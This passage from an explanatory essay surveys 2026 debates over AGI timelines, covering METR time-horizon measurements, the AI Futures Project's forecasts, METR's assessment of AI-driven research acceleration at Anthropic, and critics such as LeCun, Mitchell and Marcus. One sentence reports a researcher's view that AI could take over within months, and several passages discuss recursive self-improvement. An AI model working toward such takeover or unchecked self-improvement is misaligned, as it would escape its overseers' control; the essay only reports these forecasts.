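METR has also started to test messier work. In the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted there, was not surprised by the results and welcomed the move to more creative tests. The results are direct evidence against the idea that a model with a week-long time horizon can do whatever a professional does in a week.

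Statisticians have raised a different problem. Each doubling of the time a task takes people may not add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive. But outside that range the relationship is close to METR's assumption, so the objection hardly applies to the recent growth from hours to days.

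The individual figures are also very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and before METR added the new tasks, it called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The growth rate is much more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger human testers did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

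Critics also object that few employers would accept a 50% success rate. METR replies that measuring 99% reliability would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks would distort the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, it expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. This is reasonable but unproven. With b at 0.5, the curve above gives a 99% horizon about 600 times shorter than the 50% horizon. The curve may not be accurate at that extreme, but a model that can complete a week-long task about half the time may still not be fully dependable on tasks that take a few minutes.

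### Whether the inputs will keep growing

Exponential growth in AI can continue only while there is enough money to fund it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Companies use this revenue to buy more computing power, which lets them build better models that bring in more revenue. Part of the acceleration, though, comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth would speed up even if each company kept growing at the same rate. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that about a third of the computing power coming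 online was for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Some people with short timelines expect growth to slow. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast trend since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, which started as a small part of the computing budget. A company can increase that part quickly while it is small, but once it is a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but still gave a median of about three years to AGI. The 3.6-month doubling time suggests the slowdown hasn't started yet.

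### The AI Futures Project's model and its changing dates

To turn a time horizon into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to say which horizon would be enough and how progress will change as AI takes over the work of improving AI. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a model that does this.

The central quantity in the model is *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. More effective compute produces more capable AI, which does more of the coding and so speeds up the search for better software. Better software then raises effective compute again. The first major milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI worth more to a company than all its human software engineers. After that, the main limit on progress is "research taste", or skill in choosing which experiments to run, until AI exceeds the best human researchers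 at that too.

The model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The horizon chosen as the requirement strongly affects the forecast and is largely guesswork. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. One working year is about 2,000 hours, or 9.3 doublings from Mythos's 3.1 hours. If each doubling took four months, models would reach that horizon in mid-2029, a year later than the median he gave in April. His forecast therefore also relied on the doublings getting faster.

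In August the team added an alternative based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, supposed that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The calculation is then

log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives a date of spring 2028. Uplift has a more natural endpoint than a time horizon does, although estimates of current uplift vary widely.

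Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, his colleague on the forecasts, have moved their dates in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Rapid takeoff (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

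The rows are not strictly comparable because they use different milestones. But an Automated Coder should come before a superhuman researcher, so the last change was even larger than it looks.

Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons and the rise of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion by February, nine months after its release. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*, and later revised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rapid takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid 2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, unless AI research began to accelerate.

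By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The simulations that matched the new estimate had a median arrival date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

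When something happens that a forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance, it is evidence against the model as well as for shorter timelines. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged this and had no firm explanation of what the model got wrong. They also published quickly and warned of possible errors. Their new dates depend most on a single report, METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

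METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

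Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this might be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR thought other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, but that AI now accounted for most of the acceleration.

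Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic did not pay METR, and METR could state its main conclusions freely, so there is little reason to doubt that these are its honest views. But readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important question, what share of the acceleration is due to AI.

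If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves far more than twofold. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI progress comes from both better software and more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double its pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must be four to nine times as productive to reach that range. Because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, keeping up the new pace also takes more work every month, so Cotra guesses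 that labour must be about ten times as productive.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well. But METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and framing, and noted that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. The match is therefore weak support for the estimate, which also depends heavily on the assumption about experiments.

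The report carried weight partly because METR had been unconvinced before. In the same May review, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing evidence that the model could not automate research in key domains. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for such automation. It also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, a conclusion Mowshowitz (2026) highlights in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Some economists and AI researchers still doubt that faster research would shorten timelines much.

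Many people shortened their timelines within two weeks. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several of them, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Most of these changes followed from the same report, so they are not independent evidence.

### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also cites METR, but his main argument comes from mathematics. For a year and a half he had been one of the better-known advocates of longer timelines, because he thought models could not learn on the job as people do. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

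Patel recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could solve few problems from high-school competitions, in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Two years ago he asked Anthropic's chief executive why models that knew so much never connected ideas from different fields to discover something new. Models now do this routinely in mathematics.

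This is probably the best single example of an ability that models lacked and then gained. It is less clear that the example generalises. People remember the predicted limits that models have passed, and mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Over the same period, models have remained unable to learn on the job, which was Patel's own earlier objection.

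Patel replies that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that models are good at. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a new method produces a better model. They can find out by running it, without needing a theory of why it works. A system that kept trying combinations of known ideas would be enormously valuable to an AI company, even if it were of limited use to a mathematician who wanted understanding.

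His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher he knows, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. That may be true, but it is easier to see in hindsight. In 2015 many other combinations of ideas presumably looked just as promising, and trying each at scale would have cost money. Choosing among them takes research taste, and METR's test in which models designed useless evaluations suggests that models still lack some of it.

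Patel also reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used internal coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 during the summer of 2026. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's figure measures spending, and Anthropic's depends on what counts as leading. METR's estimate is more useful because neither figure shows how much better the resulting models are.

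### Claims that AGI is already here

Some people think AGI is already here. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026 that he thought it had arrived. Fridman had defined AGI as an AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. One successful app might meet this definition because, as Huang noted, the company would not have to last. He put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

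Greg Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he gave no threshold. If he meant the definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers most economically valuable work, the evidence is against him. METR's results show models falling short on judgment. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) considers it "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Patel is unlikely to be understating what models can do, since he expects superintelligence by 2030.

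Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who defines AGI by generality alone, has the best argument. He made it with Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. Earlier AI systems did only the task they were built for, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Large language models can discuss almost any subject, work in many languages, and attempt tasks they weren't trained on, given only instructions or a few examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig regard this generality as the important change, and later advances as improvements on it. They compare the models with ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, which was slow and unreliable but could in principle run any program.

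Examples of things that models do badly do not refute this, because a model can be general without being good. The models of 2026 also fit the description far better than those of 2023 did. But as the comparison with ENIAC shows, a machine can meet this definition long before it is useful for most work. ENIAC was completed in 1945, and most offices did not have computers until decades later.

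## The case that current models lack real intelligence

People who deny that current models are intelligent disagree about what the models lack. Some point to a grasp of the physical world, others to the ability to learn from little data or to keep learning after training, humanlike reasoning, or original thought. An advance that answers one objection may not answer the others. The objections are also less tied to AGI timelines than people tend to assume, and several of the best-known critics make them without predicting when AGI will arrive.

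### Physical understanding

At a conference in Paris in July 2026, Yann LeCun argued that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. He said a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). LeCun built the convolutional neural network, a design widely used for recognising images, in the late 1980s. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years before leaving to start AMI, which develops world models instead of bigger chatbots.

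A world model is an internal representation that predicts how actions will change an environment. *World Models* (2026) describes LeCun's version, which also fills in missing information about the present. A driver who sees a ball roll out from between parked cars infers that a child may be behind it, and can imagine what would happen if they braked or swerved. LeCun argues that intelligence requires such a model, that physical reality is continuous, noisy and only partly predictable, and that predicting text cannot teach a system to model it.

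Part of the case is that models can't predict video the way they predict text. A language model chooses its next token (a word or piece of a word) from a list of perhaps 100,000, so it can give each one a probability. But a small colour video frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256^196,608 possible next frames, a number with more than 470,000 digits. Most differences between these frames, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, don't matter.

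LeCun's solution is to predict a summary of the next frame and not the frame itself. In a simple version, an encoder E turns each frame x into a much shorter description, E(x). A predictor P takes the current description and an action a, and training adjusts both parts to reduce the error

‖P(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The encoder can then drop the leaves and keep the position of the car. Training also needs a safeguard, because an encoder that gave every frame the same description would have no error.

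In talks, LeCun has also compared quantities of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much data as 30 trillion tokens of text, roughly what developers use to train a large language model. The comparison is suggestive, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much anyone learns. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and children who are blind from birth grow up intelligent without any of this visual data.

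LeCun's favourite examples are a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and a house cat, which he thinks understands the physical world better than any language model. Waymo has carried members of the public in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel since 2020 and has since expanded to other US cities, so the driving example is out of date if it is taken to mean that machines can't drive. METR's comparison of different domains also found exponential progress in self-driving.

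The example still works as a claim about learning, though. Waymo's cars rely on laser sensors, detailed maps, and millions of miles of recorded driving plus far more in simulation, and they operate in defined areas. A teenager who has just passed the test can drive in a city they have never visited. The teenager has already spent 17 years seeing and moving, but this supports LeCun's claim that a world model learned earlier is what makes 20 hours of practice enough.

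The evidence from robots is more ambiguous. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes systems that combine vision, language and action to control a robot, and notes that developers build several of them on pretrained language models. This suggests that models can learn something about the physical world from text. But developers choose language models largely because so much text is available, so the choice doesn't show that models learn physics well from text.

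The comparison with a cat is harder to check because there is no agreed test for comparing cats and robots. A fair test might put a robot in an unfamiliar house and see whether it could get around, avoid a dog and find a way onto a high shelf, with no more practice than a cat would need.

The most direct reply to LeCun is that he asks too much of a world model. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models are already generally intelligent. In a passage that a commenter quotes on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they set a lower bar, on which a system has a world model if it can work out how things would turn out under changed conditions. Language models can do this in words. For example, they can explain what will happen to a glass pushed off a table, and what would change if the floor were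 carpeted.

It doesn't follow that models could judge how hard to push the glass so that it stops at the edge. Whether this matters depends on the definition of AGI. High-level machine intelligence requires a system to be able to do every task, including physical ones, so LeCun's objection applies directly. The expert panel's definition covers mainly non-physical work, so the objection succeeds there only if weak physical understanding also makes a system worse at law or accounting. LeCun thinks it does, because he thinks all planning depends on a world model, but models' recent record on long software tasks is evidence against him.

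In October 2024 he said that getting everything in his own plan working would take years, if not a decade. A decade from then would be 2034, a year after the median date that the safety leaders gave in February 2026. He disagrees with them less about dates than about which research will succeed.

### Learning from less data

Joscha Bach argues that current models are inefficient. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us" and would have read far less, while learning and reasoning much better. He also objects to the vast amounts of computing power that current models use for even the simplest query. His argument depends on defining intelligence by how well a system learns rather than how much it knows. François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, has proposed a similar definition.

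The gap in data is enormous. By their early teens, children have heard something like 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or around 11 trillion words:

11 trillion / 100 million ≈ 110,000

This ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because Llama 3 also learned much law, medicine and programming that a 13-year-old doesn't know. A fairer comparison gives the model and the child the same amount of language, which is roughly what the BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, does. Entrants have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, using about as much text as a person learns from, by making some changes to the model's design and training on the same text repeatedly.

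GPT-2 originally needed about 40 gigabytes of text, or some seven billion words, so the saving is around 70-fold. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, discusses this result in a 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* He had thought that needing so much data might be a fundamental feature of neural networks. Because of the result, he now suspects that companies could greatly reduce the amount if they ran short of text, particularly since larger models tend to learn more from the same data. Still, GPT-2 was far less capable than a 13-year-old, so BabyLM only partly closes the gap in data efficiency between models and humans.

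Systems that learn by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, have needed even more experience. According to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, first learned from 971,000 games between people. At ten minutes a game, that is about 18.5 years of continuous play. It then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years, at least a thousand times as long as any professional could have practised. Reinforcement learning is also a large part of how developers train today's language models.

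One explanation for the gap is that people form compact abstractions, while language models store knowledge mostly as a huge collection of special cases, each tied to a context. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) reports this view and calls learning from limited data an open problem on the way to AGI. If this explanation is right, poor efficiency is a sign of a more serious problem, because a system that has memorised special cases will do badly on new ones.

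Chen and colleagues reply that slow learning doesn't make the result less intelligent, since a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed a single year. That is true of chess, but if both masters now took up Go, one would probably bet on the fast learner, and the word "general" in AGI refers partly to the ability to learn new tasks. The reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that models aren't good at what they do, but a much weaker one to Bach, who is talking about how they would cope with something new.

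The effect of this inefficiency on timelines depends on how often it matters in practice. A company can run millions of copies of a model after training it once, so training it on 110,000 times as much text as a child would need can still be worthwhile. This works where the examples exist or where a computer can generate and check them, as in programming and mathematics, but not for a task that only six people have ever written about. Bach didn't give a date for AGI with his criticism, and the criticism doesn't imply one.

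### Learning on the job

Examples are scarcest in an individual workplace. Today's models don't do continual learning, which means learning lasting new skills from experience after training has ended. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* explains that a model learns nothing more once it goes into use. This was Dwarkesh Patel's main argument for longer timelines before he changed his mind in November.

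One can write a model's output as

y = f(θ, c)

where θ stands for the adjustable settings, which training fixed, and c is the context, meaning all the text in front of the model at that moment. Continual learning would change θ. The available workarounds change c instead. A long context lets a model see the whole history of a project and pick up patterns from it. A memory file is a set of notes that the harness saves at the end of one session and loads at the start of the next.

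These workarounds help quite a lot. If an agent in an accounts department learns that one supplier always sends invoices twice, it can save a note, and tomorrow's session will begin with that note. The agent is then like an employee who arrives every morning with no memory of the job but an excellent diary. Much of what people learn at work can be written in a diary, including names, rules, exceptions and where to find things.

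Other skills are harder to write down. An experienced editor can tell that a paragraph is wrong before knowing why, and few editors could write instructions that would give a beginner the same ability. A long context might help, because the model could read hundreds of the editor's past corrections and imitate them. But contexts have a limited size and cost more to run as they fill up. Once one is full, the harness has to summarise it or discard some of it, and a summary loses the kind of detail that is hard to put into words.

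METR's results suggest that workarounds such as notes and long contexts are adequate for roughly a working week, at least for software, since a model has to keep track of a good deal of work to complete tasks that take humans about 40 hours. But the human testers had roughly the knowledge of a new hire. The comparison therefore shows that a model can keep up with someone in their first week, but not how the two would compare after six months, when the person would have improved and the model would only have more notes.

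The leading developers also retrain, releasing new models every few months, and they can include records of earlier work in the training data. The series of models therefore arguably learns continually, even if no single model does. A delay of a few months is tolerable for general skills. Retraining is less useful to a firm that wants an agent to learn the firm's own habits, because the firm would need its own copy of the model and would have to teach each new version again.

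Developers could keep training a model during use, since its weights can still change after release. But a manager corrects an employee only two or three times, so learning this way requires the efficiency that Bach says is missing. Neural networks also tend to lose old skills when they train on new material, and a company that has tested a model for safety has good reason not to want it to change substantially afterward.

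The best argument that none of this will delay AGI for long is that the models may not need the ability themselves if they can help invent a successor that has it. Patel now more or less holds this view. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, from 2025, treats continual learning as one of six unsolved problems, along with planning, reliability and others. It concludes that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years, and that beyond then it is impossible to say whether AGI is 30 years away or 120.

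That essay also claims that large language models have made no progress on the six problems, a claim that was hard to defend in 2025 and is harder to defend now. Commenters reasonably objected that a model generalises to some extent whenever it gives a coherent answer that was not in its training data.

### A different mechanism

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human cognitive mechanisms, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Like LeCun, she doubts that language models have adequate world models, but her main argument is that their performance may not show competence. In her view, people infer competence from performance because they know roughly how other people arrive at their answers, and a model may arrive at the same answer in another way.

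Mitchell's group looked for evidence of this in 2025, using OpenAI's o3 and models from Anthropic and Google. Each puzzle showed a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver had to work out the rule that turned the first grid of each pair into the second, apply it to a new grid and state it in words. Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that when people produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models.

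In the other cases the models gave a wrong rule, or one that fitted the examples but missed the idea behind the puzzle. The models received the grids as numbers, such as 8 for light blue. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, the Google model gave a rule about the numbers themselves, which people looking at colours could never have thought of. The OpenAI model gave a rule that didn't match the examples but happened to produce the right grid.

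This is good evidence that correct answers can overstate what a model has grasped. It is weaker evidence of an alien mind, because 70% is a large majority and the number codes encouraged the odd rules. The study also found the opposite problem when the models saw the puzzles as images. They did badly, but sometimes stated the right rule and then failed to apply it, for example because they had misjudged the size of the grid. The models tested are now more than a year old.

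Chen and colleagues argue that even if Mitchell is right about the mechanism, the models are no less intelligent for it. In their view, the human brain is only one possible design for a mind, and many human traits are accidents of evolution that intelligence doesn't require. According to Johnson, they cite Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, as a reason not to demand physical abilities. They also argue that we credit other people with understanding because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should treat machines the same way.

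In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that intelligence can't consist in behaviour alone. His example is a machine that looks up its answers in an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible conversation. It would behave perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin also thinks that knowing how a thing came about is legitimate evidence about what it is. A shopper can normally identify fruit at a glance, but not after learning that people have been filling the shops with convincing imitations.

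Such a table could never exist. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 1,000 tokens is

100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000

while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin knows this and considers it beside the point, because the table is meant to show only that good behaviour without intelligence is conceivable. That much seems right. He goes further, however, and says that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes what he needs to show. The table is unintelligent because it contains every answer in advance. A language model is far too small for that, so it must work out most of its answers somehow, and the dispute is about whether the way it does so deserves the name.

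Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several intermediate descriptions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Yildirim and Paul credit models with "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that support useful predictions but not a grounded understanding of concepts. Van Rooij and Guest more harshly call AI systems "decoys", because researchers who use them as models of human thinking may mistake success at a task for humanlike cognition. According to Neuroskeptic's *AI and Human Self-Understanding* (2026), Chandra Sripada instead suspects that language models and people may have converged on some of the same principles.

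Working by a different mechanism doesn't by itself make a model less intelligent, but it does mean that users can't use their experience with people to guess where it will fail. A person who can draft a contract can be relied on to notice that two of its pages are identical, but users have to check whether a model will.

Someone who calls current models "alien" may still expect short timelines. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay called "An Alien Mind", arguing that developers grow these systems more than they design them and do not fully understand the result. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, considered it the year's most candid statement from a leading company about what it is building. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智 全人类都要刹车了* (2026), Pachocki strongly expects progress to continue at its current pace until AI can improve itself.

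Mitchell gives no timeline of her own, and mentions timelines only as one of the many things people in the field disagree about. When Riley (2026) asked her in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* whether language models were the best route to humanlike intelligence, she said that dealing with novelty takes something like a world model or a collection of them, and that she didn't think language models had that capacity yet. She is agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body.

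### Originality

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reducing existential risk, thinks models can't originate ideas. In his debate with Demski, he distinguishes an idea that is new to the world from one that is "originary", meaning that the person who has it worked it out instead of copying it. Somebody who reinvents an old theorem without having seen it has an originary idea, though not a new one. On his account, children form the concept of a chair largely by themselves and then attach the word "chair" to it. He says that language models don't learn this way and that AGI requires the ability to do so.

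He also argues that the ability is hard to build because a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through a very long and varied search, with constant feedback about which brains worked, while researchers have so far found few ideas of comparable quality. In his view, the successes of current models don't show otherwise, because the models do badly at truly novel tasks, need too much data, and accomplish much less than a person with the same knowledge would.

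Benson-Tilsen objects that people with short timelines leave out a step. They observe that models keep succeeding at new tasks, perhaps grant that the models are still bad at truly creative ones, and conclude that creative success will come soon, without justifying that last inference. Models might keep succeeding at familiar kinds of tasks for years without ever succeeding at unfamiliar ones.

Demski agrees with more of this than one might expect. He had found that a model could discuss textbook category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, without any mistake he could detect, and then made basic errors when he asked something slightly unusual. Its proofs of new theorems tended to assume what they were supposed to prove. But he thinks these weaknesses are less fundamental than they look, because developers have already changed their methods twice in ways that raised the limit on what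 a model could learn:

- A model trained only to predict human text can at best do what people can write down in large quantities.
- Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, which is more than they can produce.
- Training on problems with checkable answers removes the human from the process, since the model can keep whatever reasoning turns out to work.

Demski then asks how far a system could get by recombining what it knows. At a minimum, it might reach every conclusion that follows from existing human knowledge. Nobody has drawn most of these conclusions, because no one person knows enough. The system might also infer patterns that no text states. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write the function's code. This inference looks like a small originary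 idea, although Demski doesn't call it that.

Another participant, Mateusz, compares the debate to whack-a-mole. He argues that Demski can suggest a fix for each weakness that someone names, but should expect others that nobody has named yet. Demski answers that researchers who fail to improve a model can try again as often as they like. He adds that they don't need to fix everything themselves, because if models become good enough at AI research, the models can take over the search for the remaining fixes.

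Events since the debate have favoured Demski on the examples he gave. Models could not write a sound proof of a new theorem in 2025, but they have proved important ones in 2026. Benson-Tilsen could reply that a proof can be new and very difficult while still combining existing ideas, and that posing a fruitful problem or inventing a concept is a different ability. The evidence on that side is thinner, but in METR's November tests, models designed useless evaluations. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that Astra was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

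A weakness of the argument is that it is hard to say what would refute it. Because the models are trained on nearly everything, a critic can usually find some precursor of an idea in the training data, but most human ideas have precursors too. It would help to train a model only on text from before some discovery and see whether it could make the discovery, although a failure might just mean that there is too little older text.

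Benson-Tilsen's and Demski's timelines are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. Benson-Tilsen claims that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years. He reports that Demski gives about a 50% chance of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Someone who gave a 50% chance by 2029 and 70% by 2035 could hold both views. Demski also admits that his median moves between a few years and several decades depending on whom he has been talking to.

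### Explicit symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for many years that robust intelligence needs explicit symbols, meaning discrete items such as variables and rules that a system can store, combine and check. A chess program stores the position of every piece and checks each move against the rules, whereas a language model has to reconstruct the position from the text of the game and may get it wrong. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Marcus pointed out that it still had trouble following the rules of chess, which he attributes to the lack of a proper world model. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Hoffmann, he said that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns".

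His preferred alternative is a neurosymbolic system, which combines neural networks with symbols. Some experimental evidence supports it. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program they wrote with no neural network, which solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. When they combined it with a neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's own test, and they report that it did better than either part alone.

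*Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, an older reply to Marcus, argues that people don't have tidy world models either, and that human thought is a messy process that comes close to a formal model when it works well. It reports that a five-year-old who was asked some of Marcus's trick questions did only a little better than the language model of the time. If a child can outgrow such mistakes without gaining a new mental module, perhaps a neural network can too.

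The ARC Prize organisation, which runs the ARC tests, observed GPT-6 Astra playing unfamiliar games and found that it wrote a compact symbolic description of each one. In one game, it recorded the current level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms in its own shorthand, and it matched each operation to the exact controls. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic world models in some of its most impressive work.

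Marcus can fairly claim that he was right about what was missing. He said that systems would need symbols to do this kind of thing well, and Astra, which does it well, uses them. A critic could object that Marcus expected engineers to build the symbols in, while Astra, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, learned to write them. Marcus says it is disappointing how little is known about how Astra works, so it is too early to say whether its design supports him or the critic.

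But the more Astra vindicates Marcus about what language models were missing, the weaker one argument for long timelines becomes. Before September, someone could argue that AGI requires symbolic world models, that language models don't have them, and that AGI must therefore wait for a new kind of system. If Astra has them, the second step is now false, and anyone who accepted the first has especially strong reason to expect faster progress.

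The case still holds if Astra's symbols are unreliable, a possibility Marcus stresses. He calls the robustness of the new ability the key question. He expects the model to do best where a computer can check the answer, and suspects that open-ended tasks in the real world will cause "loads of problems". Games suit symbols unusually well because they have few objects and fixed rules, but it is much less obvious how to describe a difficult negotiation in symbols.

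Marcus rejects the claim that Astra is AGI but gives no date for AGI in that response. He has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI can do ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. In September, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them.

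## The case that capable AI will still take decades to automate most work

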